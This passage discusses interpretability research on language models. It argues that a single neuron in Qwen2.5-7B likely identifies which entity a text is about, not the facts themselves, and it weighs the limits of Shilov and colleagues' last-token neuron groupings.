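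The neuron more likely represents which entity the text is about than stores the facts themselves, because it adds a multiple of the same vector whether the question is about a singer's birthplace or her first album. Later layers would then retrieve whichever fact the question requires. Removing the neuron would block retrieval of all the facts at once, as observed, without erasing them.

Shilov and colleagues looked only at the last token, so their groups would probably miss both steps, since a model may recognise an entity when it reads the name. Of the prompts covered by the groups they classified, only 2.9% were in groups for retrieval and computation, a class that includes arithmetic and copying as well as facts, compared with 31.3% in groups for common phrases. So there is decent evidence that one neuron can identify an entity, at least in Qwen2.5-7B, but little evidence that one neuron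 holds a particular fact about it. The effects of entity cells varied between model families, so other models may not identify entities this way.
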